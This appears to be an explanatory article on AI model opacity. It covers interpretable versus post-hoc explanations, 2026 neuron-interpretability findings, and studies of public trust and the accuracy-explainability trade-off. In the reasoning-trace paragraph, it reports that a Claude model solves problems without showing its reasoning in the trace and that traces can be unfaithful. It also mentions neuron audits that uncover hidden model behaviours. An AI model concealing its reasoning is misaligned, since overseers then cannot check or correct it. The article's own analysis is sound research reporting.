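# Model opacity, trust in AI outputs, and the trade-off between explainability and capability

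## What it means for a model to be opaque and for a user to trust it

An AI model is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Most widely used AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are opaque to their users and, to a large extent, to the engineers who built them. People often call such a model a black box because it gives an output but no account of how it got there. A seller can also turn a simple model into a black box by keeping its workings secret. Explainability is the extent to which someone can get a correct account of why a model produced an output.

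Opacity is a practical problem for anyone who has to decide whether to rely on an answer without seeing how the model reached it. Developers and regulators face a different problem, because models whose reasoning people can follow may be less accurate, or slower to improve, than opaque ones.

### Why a deep network is hard to follow

A bank that automates its loan decisions in the traditional way has a programmer write rules, for instance that the bank refuses anyone with more than two missed payments in the past year. Anyone who can read the program can find the line that caused a refusal. A deep neural network has no such line. It consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a set of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

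output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer become inputs to the next, and the last layer gives the answer. The weights w and the constants b are the model's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them.

A training program, rather than a person, sets these parameters. Starting from random values, it feeds the network an example, measures how far the answer is from the right one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions the network works well, but no single parameter carries a readable rule. For example, raising a weight between two neurons in the middle of the network from 0.37 to 0.40 may raise the final score for one loan applicant and lower it for another, because the effect depends on what all the other neurons are doing for that applicant. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*,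 published by the AI company Anthropic in 2023, says that the company's researchers knew the mathematics of a trained network exactly but did not know why it led to the behaviour they saw.

### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

A single loan decision can show how the main terms differ. An applicant has held the same job for three years, has debts worth a quarter of their annual income, and missed one payment in the past year. The lender uses a scorecard that gives 30 points for two years or more in a job and 25 points for debts below a third of annual income, subtracts 20 points for each recent missed payment, and requires 40 points for approval. The applicant scores 30 + 25 − 20 = 35, so the lender refuses the loan.

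The scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning one simple or structured enough that a person can follow its actual computation. The applicant can redo the sum, see that the score would have been 55 without the missed payment, and complain if the payment in fact arrived on time.

Now the lender replaces the scorecard with a deep network that takes in two hundred facts about each applicant, including the postcode. When the network's output is a refusal, the lender looks for a reason by running a second program that changes the facts one at a time, records how far the score moves, and reports whichever fact moved it most. That report is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output produced afterwards for a model that remains opaque. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes much the same distinction. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*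 (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, quotes her definition of an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. One such constraint would be that a higher income never lowers the score. An "explainable" model, in her usage, is a black box with a second model built to explain it.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output, and it can sound convincing without being faithful. Suppose the network refuses anyone who has either a recent missed payment or a certain postcode, and this applicant has both. Changing either one alone leaves the refusal in place, so the second program treats both facts as irrelevant. It instead reports the length of employment, which affected the score slightly. The applicant reads that three years in a job was too short,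 and can't tell from the wording that this plausible reason is false.

US credit law already requires faithful explanations. Under Regulation B, as Broniatowski quotes it, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The report about employment would not meet this requirement, even if everyone involved found it reasonable.

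Many language models give a further kind of account, the reasoning trace, which is the intermediate steps they write out before the final answer. Users may see all of it, a summary or none of it. The trace is itself an output of the opaque network, and it may be unfaithful or incomplete even though it reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into the trace.

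Researchers have not settled on a shared vocabulary. Broniatowski uses "explanation" for a description of the mechanism and "interpretation" for what an output means to the person who has to act on it. In the scorecard case, the explanation is that one missed payment lowered the score by 20 points. The interpretation is that the lender considers the loan too risky for now, and that a year without missed payments would probably change the result. People differ in which of the two they can use, so anyone who calls a model explainable has to say to whom.

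### Which kinds of opacity an explanation can remove

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the second is the reader's lack of technical knowledge, and the third is the way machine learning works and the scale it needs to be useful. Each source calls for a different remedy, and a single system can have all three.

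When a model is opaque only because it is secret, its owner can fix that by disclosing how it works. If the lender keeps the scorecard confidential, the applicant understands the refusal no better than if a deep network had made it, even though the scorecard uses only simple addition. An explanation helps only if the lender is willing to include the real factors.

An explanation can remove opacity most fully when the opacity comes from a lack of technical knowledge. An applicant who has never seen a scorecard can understand its actual computation after reading a paragraph of plain language.

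Opacity that comes from scale is harder to remedy. A post-hoc explanation of the deep network gives a short account of a long computation but does not shorten the computation. If the account is faithful, the applicant learns something true about one decision, which may be all they need, but they still cannot work out what the network would do with the next application. An interpretable model does not have this problem. Publishing the network's parameters ends the secrecy but does not help much with scale, because the reader is left with billions of numbers.

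### How much specialists can read in 2026

Specialists' view of the opacity that comes from scale has changed considerably in the past year. The older view rested on cases like a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers called such neurons polysemantic because each seemed to have several unrelated functions. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field began training a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a network's activity as more readable features.

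Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this had been a misreading. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had earlier started a project at OpenAI which, in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His new estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes much of the apparent jumble to growth by association. For example, one neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never adjacent. The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars have in common,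 according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one thing, but others have reported similar findings. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that tracing a model's computation through its own neurons takes about as few units as tracing it through the features of a sparse autoencoder. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, is active for two unrelated subjects, the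 password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it adds the word "John" in both cases.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons have predictive value. They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was easy because the comparison was with random text, which seldom comes near a given neuron's subject. A harder test replaced a neuron's activity with a simulation based on its description, and this undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions capture a lot but miss a fair amount, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

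None of this makes a model readable to the person using it. The simplest obstacle is the number of parts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. As Google's Gemma 3 models increase in size, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the count rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one neuron label per second, someone reading nonstop would need more than three days to get through a single token. That probably overstates the work of explaining one answer, since Arora and colleagues' results suggest that a much smaller circuit can account for a specific behaviour, but finding that circuit takes specialist tools.

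Understanding a model's individual parts also does not amount to understanding the whole model. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed, because each fact is spread across many neurons. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that a researcher adds to a network's internal activity to push it towards some task. Each worked on its own, but adding them together pushed the model towards a third, unrelated task. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers can have names for most of the parts and still understand very little of what they do in combination.

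Interpretability research gives specialists real but limited help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap identified neurons that detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models. This work requires access to the parameters, which companies with closed models do not give their customers. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, outsiders therefore cannot check whether the findings hold for those models. A loan applicant wants to know whether a missed payment or their postcode decided the outcome. Labelled neurons are not enough to answer that, because someone must also trace how they combined in that particular case.

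### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Because users cannot inspect how the model produces an output, they fall back on trust. Trust is a person's attitude that they can depend on an output, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person then follows the output or overrides it. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves to be trusted.

A theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), describes trust as a sequence. The machine gives cues about its trustworthiness, the user perceives and interprets them, these perceptions form attitudes, and the attitudes influence behaviour. The process can fail at any step. Some cues come from sellers and are false, as in AI washing, the practice of making false or exaggerated claims that a product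 uses AI or about what its AI can do. Users also bring their own beliefs, which matter most when they know little about the system. Some people expect machines to be perfect and think people should stop using a machine after one error.

Factors other than trust also shape behaviour. A loan officer who doubts the network may still follow it because each override requires a form and a manager's signature. That officer would report low trust on a questionnaire, even though the bank's records would show high reliance.

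Users need calibrated trust, which is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. Following a wrong output is called over-reliance. Explanations are supposed to help by letting the user spot when the network has used a bad reason. Researchers have seldom checked whether explanations do this. The Air Force paper cites findings that fewer than 1% of explainable AI studies involve any users.

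A numerical example shows the difference between more trust and better trust. A system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Officer A accepts 76 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, while Officer B accepts 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. A third column shows the results for someone who accepts every answer.

| | Officer A | Officer B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
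| Answers accepted | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 (95%) | 64 (80%) | 80 (100%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 4 (20%) | 16 (80%) | 20 (100%) |
| Right accepted plus wrong rejected | 92 | 68 | 80 |

Both officers accept 80 answers, but only Officer A can tell good answers from bad. Officer B accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and would on average do just as well by choosing at random which 20 to reject. Researchers who recorded only the acceptance rate would see no difference between the officers, and might even call both well calibrated, since 80% acceptance matches 80% accuracy.

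Suppose that a persuasive explanation now leads both officers to accept every answer. Officer A's good calls fall from 92 to 80, while Officer B's rise from 68 to 80. Whether Officer B benefits overall still depends on the stakes. If accepting a right answer gains b and accepting a wrong one loses h, Officer B's change is 16b − 4h, which is a loss when h is more than four times b. Officer A's change is 4b − 16h, which is a loss unless h is less than a quarter of b. A lender can lose most of the sum on a bad loan and earns only the interest on a good one, so h may well exceed 4b, in which case both officers do worse by trusting the system more. Whether more trust is good therefore depends on which additional answers people accept and how much the wrong ones cost.

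## What people say: surveys, citizens' juries and self-reported trust

When researchers ask people whether an AI system should be explainable, most say yes. But the main studies seem to contradict each other on what people would give up for an explanation.

### How much people value an explanation

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 non-experts in the United States and Britain. In the first study, participants read that an AI is explainable if someone can explain its decision in non-technical terms, so that people can follow how the AI reached it. An explanation that fits this description is both simple and faithful. Post-hoc explanations of deep networks often aren't both, so participants were rating explanations at their best.

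In that study, 170 Americans read about twenty real uses of AI and rated how important it was that each was explainable, "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The median answer was 4 overall, 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for political news reporting and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person. A repeat of the study with representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons, using the word "understandable" instead, produced averages of 3.70 and 3.68 respectively.

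High-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points above low-stakes ones in both countries, and uses that share out something scarce scored about 0.6 points above the rest. Real uses also differ in many other ways, so Nussberger and colleagues wrote four versions of each of five decisions, such as who gets a vaccine or a standby seat on a flight, and changed only the stakes and the scarcity. High stakes added 0.85 points and scarcity added 0.49. The researchers link the effect of scarcity to fairness, since people who miss out on a loan or a vaccine want to know the procedure was fair.

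People also wanted explanations from systems that rarely went wrong. When 261 Americans rated the importance of explainability for imaginary systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, the average rating fell only slightly as accuracy rose and was never below 3.72.

The researchers then asked participants to trade explainability against accuracy on a slider, with a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI at one end and a "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate" one at the other. Zero was neutral and negative scores favoured accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a representative sample of 1,344. High stakes and scarcity had made people rate explainability as more important, but on the slider they moved people further towards accuracy. Both results can hold because people want more accuracy and more explainability when a decision matters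 more, and the slider makes them give up one to get the other. The shift towards accuracy was tiny in the larger sample, where each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity.

The overall preference for accuracy was also mild. Judging by the paper's test statistics, both averages lie only about a quarter of a standard deviation from neutral, so many answers probably leaned towards explainability. The slider also poses a strange choice, because nobody could use a system that is not at all accurate. Someone who moves it towards accuracy may still accept losing two percentage points of accuracy for a proper explanation. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

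### Five days with a citizens' jury

People can answer a survey slider in a few seconds, but the participants in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) spent five days hearing expert witnesses and arguing among themselves before they chose. The study used two citizens' juries, panels of ordinary people chosen to resemble the population, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, who received £500 for the week.

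The jurors voted on which of three systems to use in each of four scenarios. System A was an expert system, less accurate than human experts, whose reasoning a person could trace from start to end. System B was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It matched human experts, and its explanation included the variables that mattered but not how they mattered. System C was a deep learning model that beat human experts and gave no explanation.

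| Votes for each system (36 jurors) | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: below human accuracy, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: human-level accuracy, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: above human accuracy, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the two health scenarios, the jurors overwhelmingly chose the black box. They thought a more accurate diagnosis would save lives and a better match would waste fewer kidneys. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. Some pointed out that stroke patients rarely ask how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

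In the criminal justice scenario, 28 of the 36 jurors were willing to give up accuracy for at least a partial explanation. The stakes there are high too, so high stakes alone do not push people towards accuracy, even if the slider results suggest they do. The jurors' comments suggest instead that people value accuracy less when they distrust the standard used to measure it. A scan either shows a stroke or it doesn't, but several jurors doubted that an AI could judge something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend, and one thought accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective anyway. In recruitment, jurors did not believe there was necessarily one best person for the job.

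Jurors also considered what a person could do with an explanation. A rejected job applicant can use feedback in the next application, and an offender can learn what to work on. Jurors expected explanations to help people find bias too, and bias worried them more outside health care. A minority did see uses for explanations in medicine, such as helping a patient avoid a second stroke.

The way the organisers ran the juries may explain part of the contrast. In the health scenarios, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, who could speak for the people with most to gain from accuracy. In the other two scenarios, recruitment staff and criminal justice experts gave evidence, so jurors heard from users of the systems rather than from applicants or suspects. The juries also had only 36 members in total, and the two cities disagreed about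 recruitment. Coventry gave 14 of its 18 votes to System B, while Manchester split evenly among the three systems.

Professionals may see the matter differently. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians, 88% of whom preferred explainable AI. The survey did not ask them to give up any accuracy in exchange, but physicians also have their own reason to want explanations, since they often have to answer for the decision.

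### How a survey turns choices into weights

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, by Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, reports that 1,027 Danish adults gave explanation about four times as much weight as performance. This looks like the reverse of the juries' verdict on health care.

Ploug and colleagues used a choice-based conjoint survey, which measures importance indirectly, through respondents' choices. Each respondent made twelve choices, each time picking one or none of three descriptions of a hospital AI system. The descriptions varied in six attributes, each with two or three levels. For instance, the explanation could be as good as a physician's, worse, or missing.

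Because the researchers mixed the levels independently, they could work out how much each one contributed to the choices. If people keep picking systems with a good explanation whatever else comes with it, a good explanation must be worth a lot to them. A statistical program looks for a number for each level, called a part-worth, such that the sum of a system's part-worths best predicts which system people pick. The survey gave these results:

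| Attribute | Least preferred level | Most preferred level | Published weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | AI system (−1.900) | Physician (+1.900) | 46.8% |
| Explanation | None (−0.836) | As good as a physician's (+1.106) | 27.3% |
| Testing for discrimination | Not tested (−0.602) | Tested (+0.602) | 14.8% |
| Performance | As good as a physician (−0.319) | Significantly better (+0.267) | 6.6% |
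| Type of decision | Treatment planning (−0.123) | Diagnosis (+0.123) | 3.0% |
| Severity of disease | Any severity (−0.060) | Less severe only (+0.060) | 1.5% |

The published weights match the part-worth of each attribute's best level divided by the sum of the part-worths of all six best levels. For explanation, this is 1.106 ÷ 4.058 = 27.3%. Analysts more often use the difference between an attribute's best and worst levels. That method gives explanation 24.6% and performance 7.4%, so explanation still counts for more than three times as much.

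The part-worths can also be used to predict how people would trade explanation against performance. Suppose two systems differ only in these attributes. The first matches a physician on both, while the second performs significantly better than a physician but gives no explanation. Their totals are 1.106 − 0.319 = 0.787 and −0.836 + 0.267 = −0.569. In the standard statistical model for such surveys, the odds of choosing the first system are e to the power of the difference, 1.356, or about 3.9 to 1. A respondent whose part-worths matched the average would therefore choose the system that explains itself about four times in five.

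These weights depend on the range of levels in the survey. If every car in a showroom cost within €100 of every other, buyers would seem not to care about price. Ploug and colleagues made "equally good" the lowest level of performance because they assumed that no hospital would introduce an AI that performed worse than a physician. They accept that including a worse level would probably have given performance more weight. The survey therefore shows that Danes care little about improvements beyond a physician's standard, compared with the other features in the survey, but not that they would accept a less accurate diagnosis in exchange for an explanation.

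### Where the three studies disagree

The limited range explains only part of the gap between Denmark and the juries. Nearly all the jurors who rejected System C in the health scenarios chose System B, which matched human experts. The lowest performance level in the Danish survey also matched human experts. System B resembles the survey's AI that is as good as a physician but explains itself less well, with a total of −0.319 − 0.270 = −0.589. System C resembles the one that is significantly better than a physician and explains nothing, at −0.569. The match is rough because the two groups of researchers described their systems in different words, but on these values a Danish respondent would be almost indifferent between B and C, whereas the jurors preferred C by 31 votes to 5 and by 33 to 2.

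The Danes wanted an explanation as good as a physician's. Moving from that level to a poorer explanation lowered the score by 1.376, and removing the explanation entirely lowered it by only another 0.566. The juries had no option that combined a full explanation with human-level accuracy. Their only fully explained system was worse than a human expert, and it got one vote out of 72 in the two health scenarios. The studies therefore offered people different choices, and British jurors might also have given up superhuman accuracy for a full explanation from a system as good as a doctor.

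The jurors also had a week to think and listened to a kidney patient, while the Danes read in a short introduction that AI systems sometimes make errors or treat patients unjustly. The Danes could also insist that a physician stay responsible, and they cared about that more than anything else. A patient with a responsible physician may not need to understand the AI, although the physician's responsibility only helps if the physician has some way to judge the AI's advice.

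Priorities also differ between groups of respondents. Ploug and colleagues cite a survey of industry experts choosing a system for high-stakes maintenance of aircraft turbines, in which performance had a weight of 61% and explainability 20%. In Denmark, performance mattered more to younger, more educated and urban respondents, but not enough to change the broad order of priorities.

All three studies support the modest conclusion that people value explanations but will often accept a black box if it does the job clearly better. They do not give regulators a single measure, applicable across fields, of how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. Largely for this reason, Van der Veer and colleagues argue against a blanket right to an explanation and prefer rules that differ by domain. The evidence is also getting old. The juries met in 2019 and the last of these papers came out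 in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so many respondents were judging a technology they hardly knew.

### Whether explanations raise reported trust

A person may want an explanation but not trust the system more after getting one. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust.

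A correlation of 0.2 means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The other 96% reflects other factors, including noise in the questionnaires. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of this size would still mean that about 56% of people with a more explainable system than average report above-average trust, compared with 44% of the others.

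The results varied widely between studies. An estimated 78% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance (the I² statistic), and Atf and Lewis report a between-study variance of 0.009. This implies that the true correlation could be close to zero in one setting and nearly 0.4 in another, so the average of 0.20 is a poor guide to what an explanation will do in any particular product.

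The selection of studies is another weakness. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for computer science publications from 2017 to 2024 that used both "explainability" and "trust", which would miss much of the work in psychology, medicine and law. They kept 90 of 1,305 records, partly by dropping studies that did not report the statistics they needed. They say 30 of the 90 measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews, but do not explain how those interviews produced a correlation. The paper also gives two different test statistics for its main result. Its finding of a weak positive relationship is plausible, but its precise estimate deserves little confidence.

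Even a perfect meta-analysis would not settle how valuable explanations are. Rudin and her colleagues, quoted by Atf and Lewis, point out that interpretable models "could also engender distrust". If an applicant learns that a lender's network relies on their postcode, a faithful explanation ought to lower their trust in it. Explanations that worked as intended would raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, so the average correlation between explanations and trust across both might be close to zero.

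Two experiments from 2026 examined when people want explanations. In one, described in Penn State's *To explain or not?*, researchers there and at other US universities built a fake dating site and had 227 single American adults answer its questions. Participants read that the site normally found five "Top Picks" for each user. It then showed each person two, five or ten, with a message noting any difference from the usual number. Participants could ask for more information about the results before rating their trust.

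People who got the promised five picks trusted the site without an explanation. A short explanation raised trust among people who got ten, while those who got two needed a more detailed one. The people who got ten were curious too, though the researchers had expected them to accept a pleasant surprise at face value. Explanations seem to matter most when something unexpected happens, which may be why people often ignore the standard notices that apps attach to every recommendation. The study had nine conditions with about 25 people in each, so the finer differences between short and detailed explanations need a larger test.

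In the other experiment, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a case in which the court had used AI, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, explanations raised confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when people were told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation.

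These changes are large for such a scale, but they raised confidence only to just above the midpoint of 4, and most people probably still leaned towards an appeal. The researchers think explanations work mainly by making people feel that the court respects them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, an earlier paper by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, supports the idea that procedure matters. In its two experiments, people saw AI judges as less fair than human ones, but a hearing and more interpretable decisions narrowed the gap. However, the gap seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thorough consideration than from doubts about whether people had a proper say.

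The fall in appeals could be good or bad, depending on whether the imaginary ruling was correct, which the participants had no way of knowing. The explanation saved everyone an expensive second hearing if the ruling was sound, but made the loser more likely to accept a mistake if it wasn't. An unfaithful explanation might have had the same effect, provided it sounded respectful.

People's trust in an AI can also depend more on the result than on any account of how the AI produced it. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, varied both the transparency of an AI that allocated resources and whether its decision favoured the participant. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of trust and perceived fairness.

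### Why polls on distrust say little about opacity

Public opinion of AI is poor in many Western countries. In a Pew survey published in August 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (reported from Sweden by Staunstrup, 2026, in *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron*). CNBC showed Americans aged 18 to 34 the names of nine AI leaders, and most did not trust them to act responsibly (included in a Ukrainian roundup by Сизов, 2026, *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей*). In Britain, about three in five people are not fans of the big AI companies, according to YouGov polls covered by Hale (2026) in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*.

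These numbers don't measure attitudes to black boxes, because the questions were about other things. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI because of jobs, data centres or the pace of change. Nearly half of the young people in a survey covered by TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* expected AI to harm their careers, which a perfectly interpretable model could also do. People who distrust an executive are judging motives and character, and publishing a model's workings would not necessarily change their judgement.

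Opacity alone also can't explain how concern varies over time and between countries. Deep networks were already opaque in 2021, yet concern has grown since. Staunstrup also notes that confidence in AI remains high in China and in parts of Asia and Latin America, where people have no easier way to follow a deep network than Americans do.

Experiments can separate these causes better than polls. For *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson had about 9,000 Americans choose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for bank loans and pretrial release. They showed each decision-maker's error rates, so respondents could compare a human and an algorithm with the same record. On average, respondents still preferred the human. This preference came from a large group who believed that humans perform better in the real world, while a group of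 about the same size believed the opposite and leaned towards algorithms. Both groups wanted much the same performance from the decision-maker, whether human or algorithm. Much of what looks like distrust of machines may therefore be a belief, right or wrong, that they do the job less well.

Opacity probably plays some indirect part. People who cannot check a system have to judge it by what they think of the people behind it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped to design a tool that estimated their carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculation, but it did little to change their intention to use the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had made it. If that holds more widely, distrust of AI companies does more damage when their products are opaque, and explanations from a distrusted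 company may not repair it. None of the polls above tests this, since none varied how much people knew about a system while keeping its maker the same.

There is some sign that people want explanations in particular. MediaPost's *Everyone Says AI Trust Matters, But Almost Nobody Measures It* (2026) reports that people increasingly expect companies to explain what their systems do. But as with the first ratings from Nussberger and colleagues, an expectation people can state without having to give anything up is a weak guide to what they would choose.

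### What self-reports cannot show

People do not always act on the attitudes they report. In the "privacy paradox", a well-known example from privacy research, people express strong concern about privacy and then disclose a great deal. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experimental economics, argues that their concern can still be real, because they may be tired or in a hurry, or may avoid learning about consequences that would force an uncomfortable choice. The same gap could easily appear with explanations. For example, a patient who rates explainability as extremely important may never open the page that explains the diagnosis.

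People can also care more about explainability in practice than they say they do in surveys. Nussberger and colleagues mention an experiment in which people avoided an AI's joke recommendations because it seemed opaque to them, even though they knew it was more accurate than humans. Participants in their own slider studies mostly favoured accuracy, but they were judging an imaginary system and had nothing to lose. The court participants also had nothing at stake, since they had no case, legal fees or appeal deadline of their own.

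Self-reports, like the two loan officers' acceptance rates, cannot show whether trust is deserved. Irlenbusch's warning against inferring calibration from use or acceptance alone applies at least as strongly to questionnaires. The dating site's number of picks was not based on any real matching, so there was no correct level of trust for its users to reach. In the court experiment, a confidence rating of 4.22 would be too high if the AI often misled judges and too low if it hardly ever did. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a task with known right answers and a record of which outputs people followed.

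## What people do: experiments with right and wrong AI answers

To test whether people can tell good AI answers from bad ones, researchers give them problems with known solutions and show them an AI's answer to each, making sure that some answers are wrong. They randomly choose which participants also get an explanation, then count how often each group follows the right answers and how often it follows the wrong ones. These are the same two rates that separated the loan officers in the earlier example. The gap between the rates widens if an explanation improves calibration, but both rates rise if it only persuades.

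Some tasks ask for a number, such as a price, and people can then move part of the way towards the AI's estimate. Researchers measure how far the person's final estimate is from the AI's, or they calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the original gap that the person closes:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |AI's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who values an apartment at $600,000, then sees an AI estimate of $1,000,000 and settles on $800,000, has a weight of advice of 0.5. Whether that is too much or too little weight on the AI's estimate depends on the true price.

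Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for measuring what people do. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted which university students would drop out, with help from an AI. The correlation between their reported trust and how often they agreed with the AI was 0.25, so differences in reported trust accounted for only about 6% of the differences in agreement.

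Experimenters usually plant more errors than a good product would make, because studying rare errors would require a huge number of participants. People may be less watchful with a system that is nearly always right, so acceptance rates measured in the laboratory may not apply exactly.

### An early test with apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 Americans estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, most of them with help from a model, a simple formula that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its result. The formula used two facts about the apartment for some people and eight for others. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions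 gave the same rounded prediction, so nearly all comparisons between groups reflected only how the model was presented.

People who saw the two-fact formula understood it well enough to be the best at guessing what the model would predict for a new apartment. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact version as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, because it was more accurate than the participants there.

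Seeing the formula also didn't help people when the model was badly wrong. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who had the model overestimated this apartment's price compared with people who didn't, and those who could see the formula stayed closer to the mistaken price than those with a black box. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average.

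Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the formula to notice the odd apartment. In their fourth experiment, they told some participants that the combination of rooms was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

These results are a problem for the simplest argument for interpretable models. The explanation was completely faithful because the formula was the whole model, and anyone who thought about the third bathroom could have seen the mistake. But the experiments tested only two unusual apartments, one of which the researchers had invented, and the participants were not property experts. A professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms immediately and used the formula to work out how much to subtract.

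### Skin diagnosis with a written explanation

Language models can turn an explanation into a few sentences of plain prose, which is much easier to read than a formula. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how such prose affects lay people and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

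In the lay experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each one showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They judged each photograph with and without an AI diagnosis, which was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. One group saw only the diagnosis and how confident the AI was. A second also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and a third saw similar images with the same diagnosis. The fourth group read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images.

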